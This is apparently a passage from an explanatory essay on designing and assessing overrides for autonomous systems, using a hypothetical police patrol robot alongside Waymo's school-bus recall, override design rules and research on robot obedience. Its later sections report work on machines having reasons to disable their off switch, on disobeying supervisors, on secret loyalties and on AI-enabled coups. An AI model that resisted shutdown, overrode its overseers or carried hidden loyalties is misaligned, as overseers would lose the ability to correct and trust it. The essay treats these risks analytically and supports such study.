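- Exceptions: 1,000 × 5% = 50 people harmed

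Exceptions therefore cause about five-sixths of all harm, and the overall rate is six times the rate in normal operation. More generally, if *e* is the share of encounters with an exception, *r* is the harm rate in normal operation and *h* is the harm rate during exceptions, the overall rate is:

(1 − *e*)*r* + *eh*

With these values of *r* and *h*, exceptions do as much harm as normal operation once they occur in about 1 of 5,000 encounters. The formula also shows where safety work would help most:

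| People harmed per million encounters | Normal operation | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Normal operation ten times safer | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Half as many exceptions | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Each exception ten times safer | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The police force could reduce the total harm by 42% by granting half as many exceptions, without any change to the robot, whereas the developer could reduce it by only 15% by making normal operation ten times safer.

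The exceptions may still have been right, because a commander will presumably grant most of them in emergencies, when people might get hurt anyway. If 8% of those encounters would have caused harm without the exception, granting it spared 30 people per million encounters. An assessor therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the exception, which is much harder than counting injuries.

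### Why the calculation fails for deliberate misuse

The formula treats exceptions as random events, each with the same 5% chance of harm. This may be a reasonable approximation for honest mistakes, but someone who misuses the power to make exceptions chooses when, where and against whom to use it.

Suppose the hub has ten robots with 2,000 encounters each per day. At the assumed rate, the commander grants 20 exceptions a day, which harm one person on average. During a demonstration, the commander issues a blanket exception that lets the robots spray without approval all day. The exception covers all 20,000 encounters, so at a 5% harm rate the robots would harm 1,000 people that day, more than routine exceptions would harm in two and a half years. The harm rate would probably be higher than 5% if the commander wants the robots to spray people.

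A clean record is weak evidence that the power to override rules will not be misused. The 3/*n* rule assumes a fixed probability of harm, but the probability of misuse can change when a new commander takes over or when the same commander faces a riot. People who misuse a power can also adapt to the safeguards. If the force reviews every exception longer than five minutes, a commander can avoid review by granting a series of four-minute ones.

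Security engineers deal with this problem by asking what an attacker could do, rather than how often attacks occur on average. An assessor can similarly consider the worst order one person could give the whole fleet, and ask how many people it could harm before someone else stopped it. If each robot carries ten doses of irritant, ten robots can release at most 100 doses before someone refills them, whatever the commander orders. Many upheld complaints against a force should still make an assessor more cautious, but a misconduct record can't support a figure such as 1 in 100,000.

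### Waymo and the school buses

Software changes can cause unintended harm. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo's driverless taxis had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, explains how a software release of 20 August 2025 brought the two rules into conflict.

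The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was obstructing the bus, and drive past the extended stop arm to get out of the way. According to the filing, the cars already had the feature for giving way, and the fault appeared only when Waymo changed the predictions. A test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed the fault.

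NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo car passed a bus in Atlanta. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The fix stopped the cars from giving the need to clear the way priority over the duty to wait.

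The formal recall followed in December and required no further work on the cars. Waymo reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

But the cars kept passing buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a 20 November memo in which the Austin school district counted five violations since Waymo's 5 November letter about the updates. Some of the cars may not yet have received the fix, but that can't explain the violations of 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January reported in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

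In early December, the district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Even 100 faultless approaches during the test would have left an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of a violation per encounter. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test.

By mid-January, Austin had recorded 24 violations. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in the video of seven of the first 22. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The August release can't have caused any Atlanta incidents that happened before it.

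At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November fix could hardly have prevented this, because the car had already stopped and a person's mistake set it moving again. In March 2026, the NTSB was still investigating the probable cause.

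Human drivers also pass school buses, and five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Austin issued more than 7,000 citations during the school year, but Fox 7 Austin reports that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester were not cited again. The comparison is partly unfair to Waymo because its fleet meets far more buses than any single driver does. Still, a citation may change how one person drives, while a fault in Waymo's shared software can recur in any of its cars until the company fixes it.

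On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began a "recall query", a review of whether a recall worked, because most of the incidents happened after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. It lists 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta, fewer than the districts had counted by January.

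Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging. Blad quotes the company's safety chief as saying that the fleet encounters school buses thousands of times a week. If that means 3,000 a week over 25 school weeks, a record with no illegal passes would put the upper bound at 1 in 25,000 encounters. But a car can pass a bus illegally without a citation, especially where buses have no cameras.

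Waymo's fix may well have removed the fault its engineers found, but tests of that one repair don't show that the car will stay stopped for the children, because something else could still make it move. Evidence that it will stay stopped has to come from the updated cars, operating among real buses with the remote assistants at work.

Some rule changes need less new evidence because they narrow the operating context, so the system mostly continues under conditions for which evidence already exists. NHTSA records two examples from Waymo. When the company found in 2026 that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. It also restricted freeway driving after discovering that cars might enter closed construction zones. Austin had demanded a similar restriction, asking Waymo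 to stay off the roads during school-bus hours. The developer still has to check that a restriction doesn't move the risk elsewhere, since less freeway driving may mean more driving on streets with pedestrians.

### How the law treats modified systems

US federal law doesn't require a carmaker to get approval before it installs a software update, so NHTSA usually investigates after something has gone wrong. McDermid and Parsons note that regulators in aviation and nuclear power may instead want to review any change to an autonomous system before it goes live. A review gives them a chance to stop a bad change but could delay an urgent repair.

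The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider. Like the oversight duties in Article 14, these duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

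Suppose the patrol robot uses facial recognition to find suspects in the crowd, which would probably make it high-risk. If the manufacturer had planned for owners to choose a distance between half a metre and two metres, a police force could change this setting without a new assessment. If the force removed the approval rule for the spray, the change would probably be substantial, and the force would become the provider. This safeguard is limited, because for many law-enforcement uses the Act lets providers carry out the assessment themselves. The rule on substantial changes might not cover a five-minute exception at all, since the commander can grant one without modifying the system.

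American medical device law offers a way to handle frequent updates. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has had explicit legal power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each change it expects to make, how it will test the change and the risks the change might create. It can then make those changes without a new application, but it generally needs one for a significant change outside the plan.

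A plan for the patrol robot might let the manufacturer install a retrained person detector if it misses no more people than the old one on a fixed set of images. The plan could exclude any change to the approval rule. The manufacturer could then fix a detector quickly, and the regulator would still see the most dangerous changes. But a plan can let a dangerous change through if its tests measure the wrong thing. If Waymo had worked under a plan that tested only how accurately its cars predicted traffic, the August release might have passed.

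The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests to go through verification and testing again, to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers repeat earlier software tests on the new version and look for new operating states, which then need further tests. By this standard, letting the patrol robot spray without approval would create a new operating state, so tests of the old version would not be enough.

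The government can also rewrite the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the secretary how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so the 2023 requirements may already be out of date.

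The military had also changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, whereas humans now initiate the actions. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If commanders adopted the new arrangement for a weapon, a safety case that relied on a person to initiate each attack would no longer hold, even if the weapon's software stayed the same.

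## How is an authorised override designed and tested?

The patrol robot's developer can't choose who becomes duty commander, but can limit what any commander can order. The designers have to decide who holds each power, how the robot checks that person's identity, what an override covers and how long it lasts, and whether a second person must agree. They also have to plan for a failed radio link, keep a reliable log and inform the people affected. An override that loosens the robot's limits should usually need more checks than one that tightens them.

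### Powers for the patrol robot

The designers might settle on these powers:

| Power | Who holds it | Second approver | Limits | If the link fails | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | Supervisor, or anyone who presses the button on its body | None | Lasts until the supervisor restarts it | The button still works | Duty commander |
| Steer the robot | Trained supervisor | None | Ten minutes, with the one-metre rule still on | Robot moves slowly to the nearest wall | People nearby, through a light on the robot |
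| Let it block an exit | Duty commander | None | One corridor, five minutes | Exception runs to its end | Passengers, through a loudspeaker |
| Let it spray without approval | Nobody | – | – | Spray stays locked | – |
| Tighten a rule | Owner or manufacturer | None | Until the next review | Robot keeps its current rules | Supervisors |
| Loosen a rule | Manufacturer, at the owner's request | Independent assessor | One tested version, on one robot first | Robot keeps its current rules | The public, before the change |

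Stopping the robot requires the fewest checks. Vandals will sometimes press the stop button for fun, but a needless stop usually does less harm than failing to stop when necessary. Restarting the robot requires the supervisor's login, because the person who pressed the button may still be lying next to a wheel.

Nobody has the power to waive the approval the robot needs before it sprays, so a commander can't issue a blanket exception during a demonstration. Someone could still create that power by changing the rules, which is why loosening a rule needs an independent assessor.

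A password shows only that the sender knows it. If the robot also requires a physical token, a thief has to steal both. Each person should have their own login, so that the log records an individual's name instead of "control room". The robot also has to distinguish a new command from a recording of an old one. If every command carries a number that the sender never reuses, the robot can reject yesterday's permission to block a corridor when somebody transmits it again today.

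Exceptions should expire automatically, because a commander may forget to cancel one on a busy evening. The designers could also cap the total time, for example at 20 minutes per corridor per shift, so that a commander can't get round the limit with a series of short exceptions.

When the radio link fails, nobody can stop the robot remotely or cancel an exception. The control room can send a short signal every second so that the robot detects the failure when the signal stops. The robot shouldn't simply halt, since it might be standing in a doorway. If an exception for a smoke-filled corridor lapsed immediately, the robot would leave and passengers might walk into the smoke, so the designers let the exception run for the rest of its five minutes. Losing the link should never give the robot more freedom than it had before, because an intruder may be jamming the signal.

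The log should record who ordered what, when and why, and what the robot's sensors showed. To make tampering evident, the software can give each entry a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Altering an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. But a police force that holds the only copy could recalculate the whole chain or delete the last hour of entries. An outside body, such as an oversight board, should therefore receive the latest fingerprint every few minutes.

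### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues worked out many of these safeguards for armed military robots in 2009. Their "ethical governor" is a runtime monitor between the robot's controller and its weapons. It permits an attack only if the mission's rules require it and the laws of war don't forbid it. In one simulation, the governor stopped a drone from attacking enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, because the laws of war protect cultural property.

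Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, consider what should happen when a person disagrees with the governor. From the console, an operator acting alone can immediately prevent an attack. Arkin compared this control to a "big red button" in an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

When an operator wants to fire against the governor's decision, the system lists each rule that the attack would break, explains why, and requires the operator to tick off each one. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then send separate coded authorisations. The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities, including military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect operators to consider an override more carefully if they know that these authorities will be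 notified. By overriding, the operators turn the robot into an extension of themselves and accept full responsibility for what it does.

The paper's logic table has a weakness because a single override signal reverses the governor's decision, whether that was to permit or forbid firing. Suppose the governor permits an attack, and the operator notices a child and sends the signal to prevent it. If the governor detects the child at the same moment and withdraws its permission, the operator's signal will permit the attack instead. The two-person rule would prevent this only if the software checked whether the signal would permit or forbid firing. Engineers can avoid the problem with two separate commands, one that can only forbid firing and one that can only permit it.

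Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overriding a prohibition and say it may be wise to leave this power out of the design. The robot could then err only by failing to fire. The same reasoning supports giving nobody the power to let the patrol robot spray without approval.

The researchers built only part of this system. In their feasibility test, an experimenter posed as a new user, and the software correctly displayed the duties and prohibitions for two missions. The test didn't include an override, so it provides no evidence that the warnings or the second authorisation would stop a bad override.

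### What a second approver adds

Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 5% of bad requests. If two approvers must agree and their errors are independent, they both accept 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bad requests. The second approver rejects 95% of the bad requests that the first accepts.

But both approvers may be watching the same blurred video, or the second may simply trust the first. Suppose half of each person's errors have a common cause that misleads both of them. These errors let through 2.5% of bad requests, however many people look. The other half are independent and let through 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%. The total is about 2.6%:

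| Approvers | Bad requests accepted, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One | 500 |
| Two, with independent errors | 25 |
| Two, with half their errors from a common cause | 256 |
| Three, with half their errors from a common cause | 250 |

When approvers' errors have a common cause, a second approver prevents only about half of them, and a third prevents almost none of the rest. Giving the second approver a different camera view and having them decide before they learn the first person's answer would help more than adding a third approver. The second approver should also come from outside the first person's chain of command. Arkin pairs an operator with their immediate superior, but a subordinate may be reluctant to contradict a superior who wants to fire.

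A second approver also blocks more good requests. If each person wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, independently of the other, requiring both to approve blocks 9.75%. In a fire, waiting for a second answer might do more harm than a mistaken exception, so the duty commander can block a corridor alone, with a short time limit and a review afterwards.

The calculation covers only honest mistakes. If two officers both want to use the spray on a crowd, they will approve the request however well the designers separate their screens.

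### Testing the gate and the approvers

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests an approval gate in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. An AI agent requests actions, and separate software checks each request before the robot moves. In spaces shared with people, medium- or high-risk requests need a person's approval. The gate blocked all unapproved requests, and all of them went through when the researchers removed it.

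The test shows that the software enforced its approval rule, but not that the approvals were sensible, because the researchers generated them at random instead of asking people. A commander who approved every request without reading it would not have lowered the score. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave human judgement to a later study with real participants.

They also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing through the checks. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands from nowhere else. An assessor would have to verify this on a real machine, including its maintenance connections. The proof also doesn't show that the checks give the right answer. In a wider test, 17 of 507 unauthorised requests got through because whether they were allowed depended on the setting, and the checks didn't catch this.

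Once an approved action had started, the software did worse. It detected 61.3% of the violations that arose while the robot was working, but only about a quarter of the cases in which a person came too close, partly because it watched for people only in spaces labelled as shared. The overall rate mostly reflects the researchers' choice to set the probability of detection at 60% on average. For the patrol robot, this stage matters as much as the approval, because a commander may approve blocking an empty corridor and a group of children may come through it a minute later.

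If the checking software crashes, this design halts the robot by default. Qin and colleagues concede that halting may itself cause failures when time is short.

An assessor can test the approvers separately by planting bad requests among the ordinary ones in a drill. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a pair accepts fewer than 0.25% of bad requests would require about 1,200 of them, all rejected. At ten a week, the test would take more than two years.

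The assessor needs far fewer requests to find out whether the approvers make the same mistakes. Suppose both approvers receive the same 400 bad requests and each wrongly accepts 20. If their errors were independent, they would both accept the same request about once. If half their errors had a common cause, this would happen about ten times. The assessor could easily tell these results apart, and the police force could then change what the second approver sees.

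The override path also needs testing. Testers should press the stop button in every mode, including halfway through a doorway, and cut the radio link during an exception. They should send commands with expired logins, with one approval missing and with the two approvals in the wrong order. They should also try to alter the log and check whether the oversight board notices.

### A right to override for city residents

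Overrides usually belong to whoever owns or operates the machine. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes sharing them with public bodies when software controls a city's power, buildings or traffic lights. There are three levels of authority:

- The engineer on duty can pause the software for up to four hours if there is an immediate danger.
- A designated city official can pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality pass agreed thresholds.
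- A civic board with community members can suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm is material, persistent or systemic.

Any resident can ask for an override, but only the official or the board can order one of the longer pauses. The software then switches to a fallback that engineers have already tested, such as a fixed timetable for traffic lights. The city must issue a public notice, keep machine-readable logs and publish a report afterwards.

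Mushkani simulated overrides in all three areas. In the power simulation, a shortage forced the utility to cut supply. The main measure was the share of demand that customers with medical or accessibility needs lost, divided by the share that everyone else lost. A ratio of 1 means both groups lost equal shares.

| Simulation | Measure | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Ratio of losses | 5.61 | 0.69 |
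| Power | Total demand not met | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
| Heating | Uncomfortable hours for older visitors | 2 | 0 |
| Heating | Energy used | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic | Median wait for pedestrians | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Traffic | Mean delay for vehicles | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Traffic | Mean deviation from planned bus intervals | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The override moved about 35.5 MWh of power cuts from the protected customers to everyone else, without reducing the total. Heating the community centre properly took 1.1% more energy. Pedestrians waited 34.5 seconds less, while each vehicle was delayed by six more seconds.

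These results are better evidence about the fallbacks than about the people who would order them. The data were synthetic, and no official or board made any decisions. The original power controller also put the protected customers at a disadvantage, while the fallback limited the disparity by design, so an improvement was almost certain. A real board might act too late, or suspend a system that was working well. Mushkani consulted city staff and community organisations about the design and notes that real deployments would have to guard against strategic overrides.

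The paper also claims to prove that if the ratio of losses stays below a cap at every moment, it stays below the cap over the whole period. This holds under the extra assumption that the two groups' demand rises and falls together, but not in general. Suppose both groups need 30 MWh in the first hour and lose half of it. In the second hour there are no cuts, and the protected group needs 10 MWh while everyone else needs 90. The groups lose equal shares in each hour, but over both hours the protected group loses 15 of 40 MWh (37.5%) and everyone else loses 15 of 120 (12.5%). The ratio is 3, above the paper's suggested cap of 1.2. Similarly, the patrol robot needs a cap on total exceptions because a limit on each one doesn't control how they add up.

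A city could apply the three levels to the patrol robot. The supervisor could disable the spray for the rest of a shift, a city official for three days and a civic board for a month. This would let people outside the police force tighten the robot's limits but not loosen them.

### Emergency services and driverless cars in California

California already lets emergency services direct vehicles that they neither own nor operate. The California Department of Motor Vehicles announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the current rules. SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026) gave their start date as 1 July 2026.

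Local emergency officials can send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing" message, which marks an area that its driverless vehicles must avoid. The manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, vehicles already inside the area must exit. Under the California DMV's wording, the two-minute limit seems to apply to the manufacturer's instruction, and a car stuck in traffic might take much longer to get out. SFist, however, describes the two minutes as the time in which vehicles must clear the area.

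Police officers and firefighters can also deal with a single vehicle. The company must maintain a two-way voice link and respond to their calls within 30 seconds, though solving the problem may take longer. It must also give them access to the vehicle's manual override so that they can move it themselves. Every year, the company must update its plan for working with them.

A company that breaks the rules may have its permit restricted or revoked. Moon (2026) reported in October 2026, in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, that a further rule will penalise companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Even a delay of a few minutes may be too long for an ambulance crew.

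The rules respond to failures on the road. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports repeated complaints from the San Francisco Fire Department about driverless cars that entered emergency zones. During a blackout in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at intersections with dead traffic lights while they waited for a person to confirm what to do. A blackout can cause a whole fleet to request help at once. If ten patrol robots requested help together and the supervisor needed a minute for each, the last would wait ten minutes for an answer. A bill in the state senate would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor.

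The problem went beyond California. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA said that driverless vehicles were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and it demanded solutions from developers by the end of the month (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). Federal law could also limit what California may require. The law firm Covington argues in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy Duty Deployment* (2026) that the requirement for a voice device may intrude on matters that NHTSA regulates.

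With geofencing, the official sends a message to the manufacturer, which directs the cars. The cars therefore don't have to accept commands from every fire department in the state, and the manufacturer can check that a message is genuine. But this depends on the manufacturer's staff and network, which may be overloaded in the same emergency.

### Does access for authorities let intruders in?

Each organisation that can command a robot has credentials that an intruder might steal. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of losing a working credential, the chance that at least one organisation loses one in a given year is about 10% with ten organisations and about 40% with fifty.

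Akalin and Giaretta (2026), in *From Chat Control to Robot Control*, make a similar argument about surveillance. They think a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material could push manufacturers to monitor conversations through care and telepresence robots. Criminals and hostile states could exploit the same access, because designers have virtually no way to build a backdoor that only authorised people can use. Someone may leak a key, a login check may fail, or an attacker may trick a learned model. Akalin and Giaretta cite researchers who found that the robot maker Unitree had shipped commercial robots with access keys written permanently into them.

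Their argument is stronger for an override path, because an intruder who gets in can move the robot as well as listen through it. The risk also grows if authorities insist on secret access, because outside experts can't look for flaws in a system they don't know exists.

A robot that nobody can stop remotely is also dangerous. Manufacturers need a way to send repairs too, as Waymo did for its school-bus fault, so denying access to the police and fire services wouldn't remove the override path. Designers can limit what each credential can do. The fire service might hold one that only sends robots away from an area. A thief could use it to clear robots from part of the hub before a robbery, but couldn't make them spray anyone.

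The designers can also require a person to be physically present at the robot for the most dangerous changes, so that nobody can make them to a whole fleet remotely. They can cap the number of robots that one command affects, and cancel lost credentials quickly. Akalin and Giaretta warn that some intruders may still get in, but with these measures they will be able to do less.

For the patrol robot, the most dangerous credential is the one that lets the manufacturer loosen a rule. The independent assessor's approval is meant to protect against theft of that credential. If both organisations keep their keys with the same cloud provider, one break-in could expose both, so the assessor's key should be on separate equipment that the manufacturer can't reach.

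## Should a system be able to refuse an authorised order?

Separate keys and second approvers protect the patrol robot against a thief, but not against a commander and an approver who both want it to do something unlawful. If the designers let the robot refuse, its own rules could stop such an order. But the robot would then sometimes disobey the people responsible for it, and there are good reasons to avoid that.

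### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a goal may have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines how designers could remove this incentive. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but has only an estimate of what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

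Suppose the patrol robot could push a barrier across a crowded corridor. This might relieve a crush, which is worth +10, or trap people, which is worth −20. The software puts the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, so the options are worth:

- Act without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for a perfectly informed supervisor: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the supervisor allows the act only when it helps. If the supervisor errs with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth:

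0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*

This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 43%. If the supervisor decides by tossing a coin, the value falls to −1.

The margin is much smaller when the robot is confident. If the software puts the chance of a good outcome at 99%, acting without asking is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. Waiting is then better only if the supervisor errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. But designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless, and the loss grows with the number of available actions.

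People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper includes a formula for this. With one setting, the supervisor wrongly blocks the good act 27% of the time but allows the harmful one only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth 3.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

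The model's most important assumption is that the human wants the right outcome. Suppose a supervisor wants to hurt the crowd, and so allows the barrier only when it will trap people. Then *e* is 1 in the formula, and waiting is worth −8 to the crowd, which is worse than letting the robot act without asking. Obedience would still be the best choice in the game, because the game defines a good outcome as whatever the human prefers and does not count passengers' interests where they differ from the supervisor's.

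The model also covers a single decision in which the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot could learn about its objective in other ways, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### When obedience costs more than it gains

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what its supervisor wants, and may disobey. It proves that an ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and does better unless the supervisor always gives the best possible order. If 90% of the supervisor's orders are the best available, a robot that had fully learned the supervisor's aims would obey those and take a better action in place of the other 10%.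 An erratic supervisor leaves more room for improvement, but the robot takes longer to learn because each order is weaker evidence of what the supervisor wants.

The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of what people care about. Suppose the supervisor orders the patrol robot out of a waiting room because the robot is frightening a child, but its model covers only distance, speed and blocked exits. The model gives the robot no reason to leave, so it would treat the order as a mistake and stay.

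Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model omits something important obeys too rarely, and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. If the model instead includes irrelevant considerations, the robot obeys more often and still does better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend a model with too many considerations over one with too few.

They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. A robot can infer a person's preferences by picking those that make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot should obey nearly any first order, because some set of preferences will usually make that order the best choice. If it is about to disobey one, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey.

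Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations with randomly generated preferences, not trials with real people. They also assume that the human and the robot share the same goal, so their results have little bearing on cases where a commander deliberately gives an unlawful order.

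### The case for refusal

Soldiers and police officers may refuse a clearly unlawful order, and the law often requires them to. In the 1990s, German courts convicted former East German border guards who had shot people fleeing across the Berlin Wall, although the guards had acted under orders. No court can try a patrol robot, so any restraint on what it does under orders has to come from its design or from the people who command it.

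O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose building the restraint into the machine, so that an AI agent would serve its owner only within the law. An agent that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert could also commit, on its owner's behalf, the crimes that people already use computers to commit. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes the central legal idea as giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

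O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before officials entrust agents with government power, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. For the patrol robot, an assessor could send 300 unlawful orders from a genuine commander's login. If the robot refused them all, the upper bound on the rate at which it obeys unlawful orders of that kind would be about 1%, by the 3/*n* rule.

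A robot can refuse an order without having a conscience. The designers could rank "do not spray anyone who is not attacking a person" above "obey the duty commander", and the robot would refuse whenever the two conflicted.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a political argument against unlimited obedience. In a summary of the paper, they note that even dictators rely on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. If machines can do this work and are loyal to one leader, the leader no longer needs the people who might have refused. They focus on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt a coup, and think one could happen even in an established democracy.

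Ten patrol robots can't overthrow a government, but a police chief who replaced 200 officers with robots would remove a check on local abuses of power, since any of those officers might have exposed an unlawful plan. If each officer independently has a 2% chance of exposing the plan beforehand, the chance that none of them does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. With robots, if only a commander and a technician need to know, the chance is about 96%. Real officers aren't independent, since they may fear the same chief and protect each other, so a plan known to all 200 would stay secret more than 1.8% of the time.

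Robots that refuse unlawful orders would restore only part of this check. If all 200 robots run the same software and receive the same order, they will probably all refuse or all obey. Someone who can rewrite the rules could also delete the refusal rule before giving the order.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that a developer could give a system secret loyalties, much as a hidden directive in the 1987 film *RoboCop* stops a cyborg policeman from arresting executives of the company that built him. When the patrol robot refuses an order, the police may not be able to tell whether the robot is following the law or protecting its manufacturer. The manufacturer should therefore disclose every ground on which the robot can refuse, and an independent assessor should check the list against the software.

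### Mistaken refusals

Most orders are lawful, so even a fairly accurate robot would usually be wrong when it refused. Suppose commanders give 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and the robot refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse nine unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. Commanders would soon learn to treat refusals as faults and would ask the manufacturer for a way to bypass them.

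Designers can reduce these mistakes by making the grounds for refusal narrow. The rule "Never spray when more than 20 people are within five metres" requires only a count, whereas "Never use disproportionate force" requires a legal judgement. But narrow rules leave gaps, and the first rule would permit the robot to spray a single peaceful protester.

The robot may also lack facts that decide whether an order is lawful. An order to block an exit may save lives if there is smoke behind the door, and may be a crime if the commander wants to trap demonstrators. The door can look the same to the robot in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that even a machine with an exact model of what a person wanted could choose a disastrous action if it lacked information the person had. The robot could require the commander to enter a reason before it blocked the exit. The commander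 might lie, but an investigator could later compare the reason with the smoke detectors' records.

Another risk is that people will take the robot's obedience as legal clearance, which is a form of automation bias. A robot that refuses 90% of unlawful orders still carries out 10% of them, and an officer who has doubts about one of these might think, "If this were illegal, the robot wouldn't do it." Introducing refusal could therefore weaken the human check it was meant to support.

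Refusal can also make a faulty robot harder to correct. Suppose the robot has mistaken a woman for a suspect, and the supervisor orders it to stop following her. If its rules prohibit interference with an investigation, it might classify the order as unlawful and keep following her.

### Declining to act and resisting a stop

In that example, the robot continues to act against a person's order. Refusing to start following the woman would have been much less dangerous. Designers could therefore let a system decline to act but never let it resist a stop command.

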